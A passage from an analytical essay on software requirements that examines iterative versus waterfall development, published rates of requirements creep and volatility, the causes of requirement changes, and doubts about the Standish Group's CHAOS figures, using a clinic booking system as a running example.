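People used WinWin in more than 100 negotiations with real clients, but no organisation adopted the tool for continuing use, partly because its rules were too strict for negotiations that needed flexibility. Student teams at the university used the method to develop 19 applications between 1996 and 1999. By the report's count, 16 satisfied their clients, later events made 5 unnecessary, and the clients used only 7. These figures suggest that a client can be pleased with a system and still not need it, but without a comparison group they do not show whether another method would have done better.

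### How the view became policy

Iterative development is older than both the name "waterfall" and Royce's paper. Larman and Basili (2003), in *Iterative and incremental developments*, trace its use to the mid-1950s and find prominent supporters in every decade since. They quote Gerald Weinberg, who recalled that on an IBM project in 1958 everyone he knew thought "waterfalling of a huge project was rather stupid". The word "waterfalling" must be Weinberg's later label, but his recollection counts against the common story that engineers first believed in complete specifications and then learned better.

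The history is weaker evidence that these projects discovered their requirements by building. All of them avoided a single pass through a sequence of documents, but a team can do that and still know from the first day what every increment will contain. Some of the projects Larman and Basili include did substantial specification work at the start and then built in increments of fixed length, while others relied on user feedback throughout.

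Brooks wrote that much software buying rested on a "fundamentally wrong" assumption, that a customer could specify a satisfactory system, get bids, have it built and install it. In the same year he led a task force on military software for the Defense Science Board (1987), which advises the Department of Defense. According to a press report reposted in *Task Force Report on DOD software research* (Neff, 1987), the task force was convinced that the major problems were managerial, not technical. It urged the department to remove the assumptions of the waterfall model from its software standard, DOD-STD-2167, and to make prototyping and incremental development normal practice. According to Scrum Inc. (2003), in a summary of Larman and Basili's article, the standard's author had relied mainly on textbooks and came to think the standard misconceived.

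Boehm's spiral model, published in 1988, gave managers a procedure to follow. As Berry presents it, the team goes round the same four steps again and again:

1. Set the objectives for the next version, the alternatives and the constraints.
2. Evaluate the alternatives and deal with the main risks, using models, simulations or benchmarks.
3. Develop and verify the next version.
4. Plan the next round.

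Before deciding anything about the calendar, the clinic's team might spend one round finding out whether elderly patients will read a text message. Berry notes that a team may even follow a small waterfall within each round. Teams using the model therefore still write specifications, but each one applies for a shorter time.

Official rules followed slowly. The department's replacement standard, MIL-STD-498, came in 1994, and in January 2000 the Air Force adopted principles from Boehm's negotiated version of the spiral in an instruction on acquiring command and control systems. In February 2001 a group of seventeen software developers published the Agile Manifesto. One of the principles behind it is to welcome changing requirements, even late in development, for the sake of the customer's competitive advantage. This goes further than Brooks or Boehm, who treated late change as something to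 expect and plan for. The mention of competitive advantage suggests that the group was thinking of changing markets as well as users who learn from a working program.

Policy and practice remained far apart in defence. In 2019, a Pentagon advisory board noted that its study of software acquisition largely echoed earlier ones, particularly the 1987 report (Defense One, 2019). These documents show that experienced people came to believe iterative projects do better, and that this belief alone did not change how a large organisation bought software. They are not evidence that iterative projects do better.

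### When "emergent" is an excuse

The most serious objection is that calling a requirement emergent can excuse an analyst who failed to ask. Suppose the clinic's supplier says that the rule against sending reminders for cancelled appointments "emerged in use". Any receptionist would have mentioned the rule if asked what happens when a patient cancels. A supplier paid by the hour even earns more by finding out late.

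Berry describes Noriaki Kano's classification of requirements, which helps to separate the cases. Users mention "normal" requirements without difficulty. They understand "tacit" ones but don't mention them, usually because they seem too obvious, and developers miss them. Creative developers invent the "exciting" ones, which no user had thought of. The rule about cancelled appointments is tacit. The receptionist already knew it, and a good interview or a careful reading of the specification could have brought it out. The late arrival of an exciting requirement is not evidence of a poor interview, because nobody had thought of it when the interview took place.

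Some of the best-known critics of advance specification accept much of the objection. Parnas and Clements write that although developers cannot learn every fact before coding, trying to do so will improve the design and reduce backtracking. The railway experiment Berry reported supports them, since its reviewers found errors without building anything. An advocate of building first should explain why finding the errors by reading first would not have taken less work.

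But asking also takes work, and it takes more when there are more things one might ask about. Berry gives the example of QUEST, the University of Waterloo's course registration system, which checks that students have passed the prerequisites for a course. One degree programme, for people already working as software engineers, has no prerequisites, so QUEST rejected its students. Nobody had considered this case during development. Somebody in the university presumably knew how the programme worked, if it was already running at the time. To find that person, though, the analysts would have had to look for unusual rules across every programme the university offered. The omission affected 10 to 20 students a year, whom an administrator could register by hand, and Berry thinks it is still not worth changing the software. Even if the analysts could have found the omission early, finding it late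 probably took less work.

This reply works only where omissions are easy to repair, so it would not excuse one in the requirements for railway switches. It also means that the case for building to discover tacit requirements rests on cost, and no longer on the claim that they are impossible to specify in advance. I think cost is the right basis for most of them. The claim of impossibility still holds for habits that the software itself creates, events outside the project, and users who cannot describe what they want until they see an example.

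Writing a specification first and building a prototype first have both produced good software. Berry and Wing (1984) suggested that both may work for the same reason, which is that the final implementation is the second time people have thought carefully about the problem. If that is the main reason, a clinic's supplier who goes straight to the final program takes the greatest risk. Boehm later argued that agile and plan-driven methods each have a "home ground" of projects where they perform much better than the other, and he preferred a combination elsewhere.

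## How much requirements change during a project

Brooks did not say how much a specification written in advance usually misses. The amount matters to anyone signing a contract. If the clinic's requirements will probably grow by 5% before delivery, the supplier can quote a fixed price and keep a small reserve. If they will probably double, a fixed price is risky for both sides. Published figures vary widely, partly because projects differ and partly because researchers count different things.

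### Jones's monthly rates

Capers Jones, the consultant who measures creep in function points, gives the widest range. Jones puts the growth of requirements during design and coding at anywhere from under 1% to over 4% a month. Jones (2000), in *Conflict and Litigation Between Software Clients and Developers*, broke the rate down by type of software, using figures from a book he had published in 1995:

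| Type of software | Growth per month |
|---|---|
| Corporate contract or outsourced | 1.0% |
| Information systems | 1.5% |
| Systems software | 2.0% |
| Military | 2.0% |
| Civilian government | 2.5% |
| Commercial | 3.5% |

Creep is measured from the completion of the requirements through design and coding. The starting total is an estimate, so any error in it ends up in the creep figure. If an estimator puts a specification at 950 function points when it contains 1,000, and the team delivers all 1,000 without any changes, the records show creep of about 5%.

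Jones warns of a "high margin of error" and does not give the number of projects behind each rate. Outsiders can't easily check the rates because, as he points out, databases of this kind are usually proprietary.

Jones's sample is probably unusual too, because, as he notes, clients mostly call in management consultants when something is wrong. If troubled projects have more requirements creep than healthy ones, his averages are too high for ordinary work. But contract software, the kind he saw in court, has the lowest rate in his table.

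The rates also leave out churn, though Jones suggests a rough way to include it. If a screen is worth 10 function points and the client wants half its fields changed, he counts the change as about 5 points. On this basis, he writes, creep and churn together can exceed 2% a month and can pass 30% of the original requirements in 18 months, though not often.

### What a monthly rate adds up to

Small monthly percentages become very large totals on long projects, and the total depends on how the percentage works. With simple growth, every month adds the same share of the original baseline. With compound growth, every month adds a share of the current total, including whatever earlier months added. A system that starts at 10,000 function points would grow like this over 36 months:

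| Monthly rate | Simple growth | Final size | Compound growth | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 13,600 | 43% | about 14,300 |
| 2% | 72% | 17,200 | 104% | about 20,400 |
| 4% | 144% | 24,400 | 310% | about 41,000 |

Jones's method implies simple rather than compound growth. He expresses his rates as a percentage of the original specification and converts growth of 12% in a year to 1% a month by dividing by 12. The compound rate would be about 0.95% a month.

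Even the figures in the simple column are higher than Jones expects for a real project. He writes that another 3,000 function points are "easily possible" for a system of this size and length. That is 30% growth over the whole project, or 0.83% a month, which is lower than any rate in his table. Yet the abstract of the same article gives a rate of requirements change of more than 2% a month, which would add more than 7,200 function points over 36 months.

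The two figures are compatible if the growth lasts for only part of the project. At 2% a month, adding 3,000 function points would take 15 months. Jones's estimating tool is based on a similar assumption. For a 10,000-point system, it predicts creep of 150 function points a month and 2,687 in total, or just under 18 months' worth. For a 100-point program, it predicts 2 a month and 4 in total. Multiplying 2% a month by the full length of the project would therefore overstate the growth, because the months spent writing the requirements don't count and the testing months may add little.

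Jones writes that creep can approach or exceed 50% for the largest systems, of up to 100,000 function points. In his 2000 article, such a system takes about 74 months on average, so 50% creep is again only about 0.7% per month of the project.

On the question Brooks left open, the same tool predicts that the initial requirements will be 95% complete for a program of 100 function points and 60% complete for a system of 10,000. Nobody outside can inspect the model's data, so these figures are better read as Jones's opinion than as measurements. Still, it is plausible that initial requirements are less complete for larger systems. One person can think through a small program, but a large system may have more than a thousand users, and no single representative knows what they all do.

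### Short projects can grow faster

A monthly rate of requirements change does not by itself show whether a project is in trouble. Kulk and Verhoef (2008) looked for a better way to tell in *Quantifying requirements volatility effects*, and Kulk explained his model in an interview with Computable, a Dutch IT publication.

Kulk treats growth like interest in a bank account. In his view a change never stands alone, because it always leads to further work. If the clinic adds text messages, for example, it will also need a field for mobile numbers and a way for patients to opt out. The usual compound-interest formula then gives the rate:

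monthly rate = (final size ÷ initial size)^(1 ÷ number of months) − 1

The clinic's system grew from 400 to 440 function points in four months, which is 2.4% a month by this formula and 2.5% with simple growth. The choice of formula hardly matters over such a short period. Kulk says that Jones also uses the compound principle, but that claim is hard to reconcile with Jones's worked example.

The new element in Kulk's model is the length of the project. He attributes to Jones the view that growth of 2% to 5% is manageable. The projects Kulk studied had rates in that range, but some successful ones had grown by 10% to 15%, and these were often short. (He doesn't give a period for these percentages in the interview. Jones quotes his by the month, so Kulk's are presumably monthly as well.)

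A project that grows at a compound rate of 12% a month will be 40% larger after three months, which a team might well cope with, but 59 times its original size after 36 months. Even at 5% a month, a system becomes nearly six times as large in three years. A company that uses 5% a month as the warning threshold for every project will flag some healthy short projects and flag long ones much too late.

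Kulk's model is meant to let a company compare short and long projects and see when one is getting out of control. Verhoef published it as a spreadsheet where a company enters its own figures. The company can then decide to refuse further requirements or introduce them more slowly.

Short projects also tend to be small, so a single request can change the growth rate a lot. A new feature worth 40 function points adds 10% to the clinic's system but only 0.4% to a system of 10,000 function points. This may explain some of Kulk's high rates, even if people behaved no differently on those projects. His successful projects are good evidence that no single limit on growth applies to every project, but weaker evidence that fast growth does no harm, since a short project may finish before the extra work causes problems.

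### One release, month by month

Jones and Kulk both reduce a project to an average rate, which hides when the changes arrive. Nurmuliani and colleagues give monthly figures for one release at Global Development Systems, the company whose change-request forms they studied. The product was business software that customers used to develop software of their own. A typical release had around 8 million lines of code and about 180 full-time developers. The team followed the waterfall model, and the project took 16 months. The researchers charted its volatility for eight months of 2002:

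| Month | Volatility |
|---|---|
| April | 6.90% |
| May | 16.85% |
| June | 4.44% |
| July | 6.45% |
| August | 4.83% |
| September | 1.02% |
| October | 0.68% |
| November | 0.00% |

Requirements changes peaked as the team finished analysing the requirements and started on the design, while reviewers were still reading the specification. A smaller rise followed in July, at the end of the design phase, and by September hardly anything was changing. A constant monthly rate, simple or compound, would describe this release badly.

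Nurmuliani and colleagues report an overall change rate of 6% and call it tolerable. This figure appears to be the average for the seven months in which any requirements changed (5.9%), not the share of requirements that changed during the release. The monthly rates add up to about 41%, but that isn't the share either, because some requirements may have changed more than once.

Of the 78 change requests, 42 were about requirements, but that count understates how many requirements changed. The paper doesn't give the total number of requirements, but its percentages for September and October would fit three changes and then two in a set of about 294 (or six and four in a set twice as large). If there were around 294 requirements throughout, about 120 changes were made over the eight months, nearly three for every request. Some requests did cover several requirements, such as one that reworded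 a group of them because the capabilities of the screens had changed.

The paper is also inconsistent about the period the 78 requests cover. Nurmuliani and colleagues write in one passage that they collected the requests during the last six months of the project, and in another that engineers submitted them over the full 16 months. The requests cannot all date from the last six months, because the researchers describe a sharp rise between March and April 2002 and their chart continues until March 2003. Perhaps they spent six months gathering forms from the whole project. But they also report an average of two to three requests a week, and 78 requests over 16 months is barely more than one a week. These inconsistencies don't change the monthly percentages, but they leave some doubt about whether the set of requests is complete.

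The rate also depends on how detailed the counted requirements are. Nurmuliani (2007), in *Investigating Requirements Volatility during Software Development Projects*, labels the figures for this release as rates for low-level requirements, and charts high-level and low-level requirements separately for a second release. At the clinic, "patients can book online" would be a high-level requirement, and "the form rejects dates in the past" a low-level one. The manager could change a dozen low-level requirements without changing the high-level one, so the clinic could truthfully report a high or low rate for the same month, depending on which level it counted.

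The figure of 41% in eight months is far above anything in Jones's table, but it measures volatility, and only the net growth within it can be compared with Jones's creep. Among the 37 requests that contained a single type of change, 21 added requirements, 8 deleted them and 8 modified them, so additions exceeded deletions by 13, or about a third of the total. If the requests were of similar size, the requirements grew by about a third of 41%, or 14% over eight months, which is 1.8% a month. Jones starts counting only when the requirements are complete. From June onwards, the same calculation gives growth of about 6% in six months, or 1% a month. The conversion is rough, and it uses numbers of requirements where Jones uses function points, but the result falls in the lower half of his range.

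NASA plans for a good deal of requirements change before a design is final. Its *Software Requirements Volatility* sets limits of 40% at the critical design review, when engineers check the detailed design, 20% at the system integration review and 10% at the test readiness review. NASA considers volatility above these limits a significant risk to schedule and budget. If volatility accumulates from the baseline, the Australian release had reached about 35% by the end of its design phase, just under the 40% limit.

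### Maintenance releases and agile teams

Jones estimates that requirements keep growing after delivery, by 4% to 15% a year for as long as people use the software. This is 0.3% to 1.25% a month, mostly slower than during development. Some years in his ten-year projection for a large system fall outside the annual range. For example, growth is 21% in the fourth year, because sellers of commercial software occasionally have to add major features to keep up with competitors.

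These figures describe how a product grows from one year to the next. *An examination of the effects of requirements changes on software maintenance releases* (Oman, Stark and colleagues, 1999) looks at changes to the plan for a single maintenance release. It focuses mainly on how such changes affect the release, and Nurmuliani and colleagues cite it for the effect on schedules. A rate from a maintenance release would be hard to compare with Jones's. If a team plans ten repairs and improvements for next month and the client adds one urgent request, the plan has grown by 10% in a few weeks, while the product has hardly changed.

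Comparable rates for agile teams are hard to find, partly because measuring a rate requires a baseline. Slides by the USC Center for Systems and Software Engineering suggest that, where a project has no baseline, researchers count changes to operational capabilities, meaning things the system can already do for its users. If the clinic's receptionists ask for a column of languages in their working calendar, that counts as a change, but it doesn't count if they change their minds about a waiting list that nobody has built yet.

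This definition is reasonable, but it makes requirements appear to change less in agile projects than in specification-first ones. A specification-first team that revises its plan for the waiting list has to record a change, even if nobody has written any code for it. The slides also exclude repairs to defective requirements, whereas Nurmuliani and colleagues counted corrections of wrong requirements. The counting rules alone could therefore explain a low agile rate next to a high waterfall rate.

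Surveys can include teams that never had a baseline, because they ask people how much their requirements changed. *Scope Creep or Embrace Change* (2018) surveyed 70 software professionals about the degree of requirement change, the use of agile methods and the success of projects. A survey like this records people's impressions rather than a monthly count.

### Counted change and remembered change

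People's impressions of how much requirements change may be unreliable. In an industrial case study published in 2005, Loconsole and Börstler found no correlation between how volatile people thought the requirements were and how many changes were recorded. The requirements were written as 14 use case models, which describe how users interact with a system. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate correlation, so the finding is a reason for caution about surveys but doesn't prove that people's impressions are worthless.

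There is also the innocent explanation that developers remember the one change that ruined three weeks of work and forget twenty rewordings, while the count weights all of them equally. Developers' memories may therefore be a better guide than the record to how much trouble the changes caused, but a worse guide to how many there were.

Creep has a related weakness as a measure of discovery. Ovaska used it to measure emergent requirements in an e-commerce case, but a requirement that somebody forgot to write down adds to creep in the same way. A discovery that only alters an existing requirement may not add to it.

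For large systems that a team specifies first and then builds over a year or more, the best-supported estimate is that requirements grow by a net 1% to 2% or so a month between the finished specification and the end of coding. Rates in Jones's table go up to 3.5%, but his own examples and the Australian release are lower. A buyer with 18 months of design and coding ahead can expect requirements to grow by roughly 18% to 36%. That range is very uncertain because it depends on proprietary data and a single well-documented release. The number of individual changes will be several times higher than the net growth suggests, and many will arrive while people are still reviewing the specification. These figures are little use for a clinic's booking system that takes two months to build. Its supplier would learn more from the records of its last few projects.

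## Why requirements change, and how much could have been known earlier

Careful specification can prevent a change only if somebody could have known about it in time. A longer requirements phase should therefore greatly reduce the number of changes if most of them repair omissions that a good interview would have caught. It will help little if most come from new laws or from things people notice only in a working program.

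Harker, Eason and Dobson made an early attempt to sort changes by origin in 1993. They separated stable requirements from five kinds that change, which Nurmuliani and colleagues list as mutable, emergent, consequential, adaptive and migration requirements. At the clinic, they might look like this:

- Mutable requirements respond to demands from outside, such as the health ministry's order to let parents book for their children.
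- Emergent requirements come out of people's involvement in the development, such as the receptionist's column of languages.
- Consequential requirements result from using the system, such as the rule against double booking once patients have started to reserve two slots.
- Adaptive requirements arise because people do the same task differently. One doctor sees patients strictly by appointment and another keeps an hour free for walk-ins, so the calendar has to suit both.
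- Migration requirements come from moving to the new system. If the clinic keeps its paper diary for the first month, the software needs to print a page to paste into it.

These classes sort changes by where they start, not by whether anyone could have foreseen them. The column of languages and the rule about cancelled appointments would both count as emergent, although the receptionist could have told any analyst about cancellations. The manager can probably plan for the paper diary, but she would have to guess at the double booking.

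### The Australian requests, sorted by reason

The Australian release has the best published list of reasons. Nurmuliani and colleagues gave a reason for each of the 37 requests that contained a single type of change. They name three main causes: changing market demands, the developers' growing understanding of the product, and the organisation's own goals and policies. They don't say how many requests each cause explains, but their labels make it possible to separate changes due to learning from changes due to outside events or management decisions. The division below is not theirs, and some of it is debatable.

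| Reason | Requests | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Design improvement | 12 | Learning |
| Clarification of wording | 3 | Learning |
| Missing requirement | 2 | Learning |
| Redundant function | 2 | Learning |
| Erroneous requirement | 1 | Learning |
| Conflict between functions | 1 | Learning |
| Enhanced functionality | 6 | Outside or decision |
| Product strategy | 4 | Outside or decision |
| Obsolete function | 3 | Outside or decision |
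| Defect in an earlier release | 2 | Outside or decision |
| Reduced scope | 1 | Outside or decision |

On this division, 21 of the 37 requests (57%) came from learning and 16 from outside or from decisions.

Some of the labels are doubtful. The company's forms said little about the reasons for requests, so Nurmuliani relied partly on her own understanding and partly on conversations with the project manager and the people who had filed them. Her 2007 thesis, which describes every request, changes a few labels. Design improvements fall from 12 to 9 and missing requirements from 2 to 1, while enhancements rise from 6 to 10. These changes alone reduce the share of requests attributed to learning to 17 of 37.

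Her descriptions also suggest moving some requests in the other direction. Two requests fixed defects that users had reported in an earlier release, so people learned about them by using the software, though not this version. One of the three "obsolete" functions was removed because further design work showed that it had no value to users, which is also learning. However, the marketing group had a part in three of the "design improvements", including one that let an installation program run without asking the user anything, so those three may have been things customers wanted.

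| How the 37 requests are labelled | From learning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 labels, with the earlier defects and one obsolete function moved to learning | 24 | 65% |
| 2004 labels | 21 | 57% |
| 2007 labels | 17 | 46% |
| 2007 labels, with three design improvements moved to outside | 14 | 38% |

So about half the requests came from learning, though the uncertainty is large. Counting requests also gives a request that changed one requirement the same weight as one that changed eight. When Nurmuliani counted individual requirements instead, enhanced functionality was the most common reason for change, and it also ranked first among the reasons that took the most effort. Learning therefore probably accounts for a smaller share of the work than of the requests.

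Almost all the people who did the learning were developers. The company had little direct contact with its customers and heard what they wanted through a marketing division in the United States. Typical change requests were to simplify a multi-line display to save effort, or to drop an upgrade function because another utility could do the job. This is good evidence for Swartout and Balzer's claim that implementation changes the specification, but almost none for Brooks's claim that clients don't know what they want, since the clients were not there to see the software.

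The labels are also a poor guide to what people could have known earlier. Nurmuliani and colleagues define a missing requirement as one that people did not capture when they first defined the product, or that they discovered after detailed design. The same label can therefore cover both oversights and real discoveries.

To check her categories, Nurmuliani wrote the change requests on cards and asked the company's engineers and managers to sort them into groups of their own choosing. One project manager separated missed requirements that "should be captured in the beginning" from additions that came out of detailed design. Several colleagues also sorted the cards by reason but chose different groups, and others sorted by effort or by the effect on the schedule, so people who had worked on the same product classified its changes differently.

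A careful reader might have found the faults behind roughly a quarter of the requests (9 of 37) in the document before design began. These were three clarifications, two missing requirements, two redundant functions, one error and one conflict. The 12 design improvements would probably have been harder to find without doing some design.

### A government project that rated its own changes

A software company with offices in England and Ireland recorded every requirements change on a government contract between April 2009 and August 2010. About 15 developers and analysts worked on the project, following a strict waterfall process. For each change, the project manager judged whether the team could have discovered it earlier with more time or different techniques.

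The project delivered 240 requirements and recorded 282 changes. The changes took 2,405.5 days of work, or 57% of the project's 4,222 days. Researchers working with the company sorted the changes using a scheme that experienced project managers had helped to build. Its five classes are based on whether a change starts in the market, the customer's organisation, the vision of what the product should be, the detailed specification or the technical solution.

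Only one change came from the market, as one would expect when the software has a single customer. Leaving out that change and 12 deletions that cost nothing, 269 remain. The counts in this table are estimates that fit the published percentages and statistical tests:

| Where the change started | Changes | Most often found through | Judged almost impossible to find earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's organisation | 27 | Events outside the project (59%) | 26% |
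| Vision | 24 | Demonstrations (50%) | 4% |
| Specification | 182 | Testing (63%) | 2% |
| Technical solution | 36 | Turning one piece of work into the next, such as a specification into code (100%) | 3% |

Changes from the customer's organisation were the most expensive on average, followed by changes to the vision. But specification changes were so numerous that they accounted for 46% of the cost.

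Specification changes also arrived late, more than half of them during user acceptance testing, when the customer tries the finished system before accepting it. Most organisational changes and nearly half of the vision changes appeared while analysts were still defining the functions. The remaining vision changes went unnoticed throughout building and testing, until users tried the system. Most technical changes appeared during building and testing.

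This appears to strongly support careful specification. Specification changes were by far the largest group, and the project manager thought that many of them could have been found earlier, yet more than half of them came up only in the last round of testing. Across all classes, the manager rated only about 5% of changes as almost impossible to anticipate. One was a new list of web browsers that the system had to support, which followed the customer's study of which browsers its staff used.

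However, "different techniques" can include showing people a prototype. The company's example of a change that the team could easily have found earlier was a modified screen layout. An analyst might get that from an interview, but an advocate of prototypes would say that people can judge a layout only when they see it. The ratings therefore show that the team could have learned many things sooner, but not that it could have done so without building a prototype. They are also one person's judgments in hindsight, when most omissions look obvious.

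The customer and the company also had to agree whether each change corrected a defect or was an opportunity to improve on the original agreement. Defects made up about 24% of the cost and opportunities 71%, and the two sides could not agree about the rest. More than half of the specification changes were labelled opportunities, so even in that class the original document was often not at fault. The labels should be treated with some caution because they determined what the customer paid for, which gave the company a reason to prefer "opportunity".

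A team that can't foresee a specific change may still be able to guess which requirements will change. After the project ended, the researchers compared how much each requirement had changed with three characteristics that the company expected to matter: its complexity, its novelty and how closely it depended on other requirements. Forty requirements never changed, while 31% of all requirements accounted for 80% of the cost of change.

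Dependency was the best predictor of change, with a correlation of 0.59 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Requirements that were complex for the business changed no more than simple ones, and technically complex ones changed slightly less, perhaps because the analysts had taken more care over them. When requirements were new to the business, events in the customer's organisation caused more change (0.42), but faults and gaps in the specification caused less (−0.25). The people who rated the requirements already knew how the project had gone, which may have influenced their ratings, so these patterns need testing on a new project before a team relies on them.

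### Avoidable and unavoidable causes

Evidence of this kind is rare. In *Causes of Requirement Change*, Bano, Imtiaz and colleagues searched six databases up to March 2009 for empirical studies of why requirements change. Their main search returned 2,858 results, but only five papers qualified. One of the five was the 2004 article on the Australian release, so their list of causes does not independently support that article's findings.

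They divide the causes into two groups, borrowing Brooks's terms "essential" and "accidental". Essential causes are those the project cannot control:

- market demands
- a changing environment
- changes in the organisation's policy
- developers' growing understanding of the product
- users' growing understanding of the system

Accidental causes are those it could have avoided:

- a vague vision or strategy for the product
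- a business case that nobody examined thoroughly
- important stakeholders who were not involved
- unknown dependencies between projects
- requirements that nobody specified or analysed well enough
- poor user manuals or training

This is a sensible list for a project manager to check before starting. It doesn't settle how much change is avoidable, because it counts causes rather than the changes each one produced. Classing both kinds of learning as essential causes is also a judgement rather than a finding. Users who learn something from a screen in month ten might have learned it from a sketch in month two. Equally, a key stakeholder who attends every meeting may still not know what she wants.

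### What people changed after seeing a prototype

To test IKIWISI directly, researchers would ask users for their requirements, show them a prototype, and count what the users changed. None of these studies did quite that. The closest is a case study of an Israeli simulator, in which a participant describes what a prototype revealed.

*A Method for Extracting and Stating Software Requirements* (Ravid and Berry, 2000) describes a system that projects moving infrared images to test missile seekers, the sensors that guide a missile to its target. Ravid was the project's software system engineer. The developers had never built anything similar, and the users struggled to define their needs because the system would completely change how they worked. The customer requested a system that would let an operator define scenarios, run them and analyse the results. Ravid and Berry remark that a request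 like this covers a lot but gives very little detail.

After several frustrating attempts to finish the specification on paper, the team built a prototype of the user interface. The prototype exposed major misunderstandings with the customer and many contradictory requirements. It also led the team to specify connections, missing from the customer's original documents, to software for generating scenarios and analysing data. Most of the first prototype turned out to be "totally wrong", and the team threw it away and based the final system on a second one.

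Users asked for more after they saw the prototype. Developers often treat this as a drawback of prototyping because it makes the project bigger. Ravid and Berry accept that prototypes encourage extra requests, but they think most of these would have come anyway, much later, once people were using the system. Their opinion is informed by first-hand experience, but nobody could observe what would have happened without the prototype.

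The case is good evidence that a prototype can reveal serious errors that went unnoticed in documents, but weaker evidence that the users could not have stated their needs. They were unfamiliar with the data-flow diagrams and other models that the developers used, so when they approved a document they often meant only that it looked professional and mentioned most of what they had asked for. A specification in plain language might have exposed some of the same misunderstandings. The users could also be clear about what they wanted. They asked for a visual way of defining scenarios because they did not want to remember the syntax of a written language for the 10 to 15 years they expected to use the system, and they could have said this without a prototype.

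Tamai and Itou's 1993 study of two Japanese projects provides some figures on timing. Bano and colleagues reproduce its figures for backtracking, which means returning from a later phase to an earlier one. In the project without a prototyping stage, 40% of all backtracking went back to requirements analysis, with 26 of the 40 percentage points coming from detailed design or later. In the project with a prototype, the share was nearly the same, at 42%, but 38 points came from the prototyping stage and only 2 from detailed design or later.

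We would expect this if prototypes lead to earlier discoveries but not fewer of them. But the figures come from two different projects and are shares of all backtracking, so the second team may have backtracked more or less often overall. The figures also don't show whether users were reacting to something they saw or developers had found a technical problem while building it.

On the government project, about 12 of the 24 vision changes came to light when someone presented or reviewed part of the system. These were only 4% of all the changes, and the study counted ordinary discussions and reviews as demonstrations, as well as prototypes. So there is some evidence for IKIWISI ("I'll know it when I see it"), but not much, and it doesn't support the idea that most late requirements are of this kind.

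### Three kinds of late need

At least three situations can lead to the same change request, but people on both sides of the argument tend to treat all late-emerging needs alike.

In the simplest case, somebody could have stated the need from the start but nobody asked, as with the clinic's rule about cancelled appointments. The simulator's missing connections to other software probably belong here too, if the researchers were already using that software.

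In other cases, people recognise what they need only when they see it. The clinic's receptionist may be unable to say how much of the week she wants on the screen, but when she sees three days at a time, she will know that is too few.

Finally, the need may not exist yet. The Australian company had to change its product when its corporate identity changed, and it had to drop one version of the Unix operating system because Oracle's database did not support it. On the government project, changes discovered through outside events accounted for 16% of the cost of change. That is a reasonable first guess at the share no technique would have removed.

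It is hard to tell the first two situations apart afterwards, because a user who recognises a need on sight will often say that it was obvious all along. An analyst can distinguish them by asking a specific question before showing the user anything. For example, the analyst could ask the receptionist what patients want to know about the doctors when they ring up. If she mentions languages, the clinic didn't need a prototype to discover that column. If she doesn't, but notices that the column is missing as soon as she sees the screen, that is a genuine case of IKIWISI. A study that did this with a few hundred requirements would be more informative than any existing list of causes.

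Many of the Australian changes fit none of these situations. They came about because the developers found out what was difficult to build, or what the product could already do, not because anyone's needs had changed or come to light. Starting the design earlier might have prevented those changes, but more interviews with customers would not have.

A reasonable guess is that better specification could remove a quarter to a half of the change in a waterfall project. The lower figure matches both the share of Australian requests that a careful reader might have prevented and the share of cost attributed to defects in the government project. The upper figure is roughly the share of cost from all of that project's specification changes, and reaching it would probably require showing people sketches and prototypes as well as asking them questions. Both figures come from very little data. Even the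 upper figure leaves half the change in place, so a client who pays for an excellent specification should still set money aside for changing it.

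## Whether changing requirements cause projects to fail

Changes to requirements cost money. On the government project that recorded 282 of them, they took up more than half the work. But a project can cost more than planned without failing, for example when a client asks for more, pays for it and is glad to have it. People often claim that changing requirements are also a leading cause of failure, and they often cite the Standish Group, a Boston research firm whose CHAOS reports have tracked the results of software projects since the mid-1990s.

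### What the Standish Group asked

The first report, the Standish Group's *CHAOS* (1995), drew mainly on a survey of 365 IT executives, whose answers covered 8,380 applications. It sorted projects into three groups:

- A successful project finished on time and on budget, "with all features and functions as initially specified".
- A challenged project finished and went into operation, but it was late, over budget and had fewer features than specified.
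- An impaired project ended in cancellation.

Only 16.2% of projects were successful, while 52.7% were challenged and 31.1% impaired.

The survey also asked executives for their opinions on what gets projects into trouble. Changing requirements came third for challenged projects and sixth for cancelled ones:

| Reason | Challenged projects | Cancelled projects |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of user input or involvement | 12.8% | 12.4% |
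| Incomplete requirements | 12.3% | 13.1% |
| Changing requirements | 11.8% | 8.7% |
| Lack of executive support | 7.5% | 9.3% |
| Lack of resources | 6.4% | 10.6% |
| Unrealistic expectations | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| Nobody needed it any longer | not listed | 7.5% |

The percentages are shares of the answers, not of the projects, so they don't mean that changing requirements caused the problems in 11.8% of challenged projects. The answers are also general opinions, and an executive could blame changing requirements without having looked into why any particular project was late.

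Both sides of the argument can use this table. "Incomplete requirements" suggests that people should have specified the requirements better, and "lack of user input" could mean either too few interviews or too few early versions for users to look at. The Standish Group itself wrote that a frozen design cannot accommodate changes in business practices, and recommended delivering software in small pieces, early and often.

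Part of the link between change and failure also comes from how success is defined. Suppose the clinic's manager drops two of the original 100 requirements because the receptionists would never use them, and the supplier finishes the rest on time and under budget. The project cannot count as successful, because it lacks two features from the initial specification. It doesn't count as challenged either, because it was neither late nor over budget.

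The report describes two cancelled projects in some detail and cites changing requirements as a cause in one of them, CONFIRM, a $165 million reservation system for hotels and rental cars. Its main explanation for that failure is that too many executives were managing the project at once. It also lists constant changes, along with incomplete requirements and a lack of user involvement. The report then scores projects against ten criteria for success. One is a clear statement of requirements, but none is about keeping requirements stable. Banco Itamarati, a Brazilian bank, got no points for clear requirements, but the report still counts its project as a success.

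### Doubts about the figures

The best-known number in the Standish report is an average cost overrun of 189%. Jørgensen and Moløkken (2006), in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, compared it with three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992, which had found overruns of 33% or 34%. They could not establish what the 189% meant, because Standish had written in one place that costs overran by 189% and in another that they came to 189% of the estimate, which is an overrun of only 89%. Recalculating the average from Standish's own breakdown gave a figure close to 89%. When they asked how Standish had selected its projects, it answered that telling them would be like giving its business away.

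Standish's selection of projects matters more than the overrun for the question of causes. Jørgensen and Moløkken found a later publication in which the company said it had asked a random sample of executives "to share failure stories". If so, the survey shows what executives blame when projects fail, but it can't show whether requirements changed any less on projects that went well.

Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, gave a different account in Hartmann's interview, *Jim Johnson of the Standish Group*. Asked whether the company looked for failures, he said that the survey had not asked for failed projects, that the original was a mass mailing with a low response, and that the company's methods had always been public. Outsiders could not check this against the data. Ten years later, Johnson and Mulder (2016) wrote in *CHAOS Chronicles, focusing on failures and possible improvements in IT projects*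 that Standish had kept its data private for 22 years.

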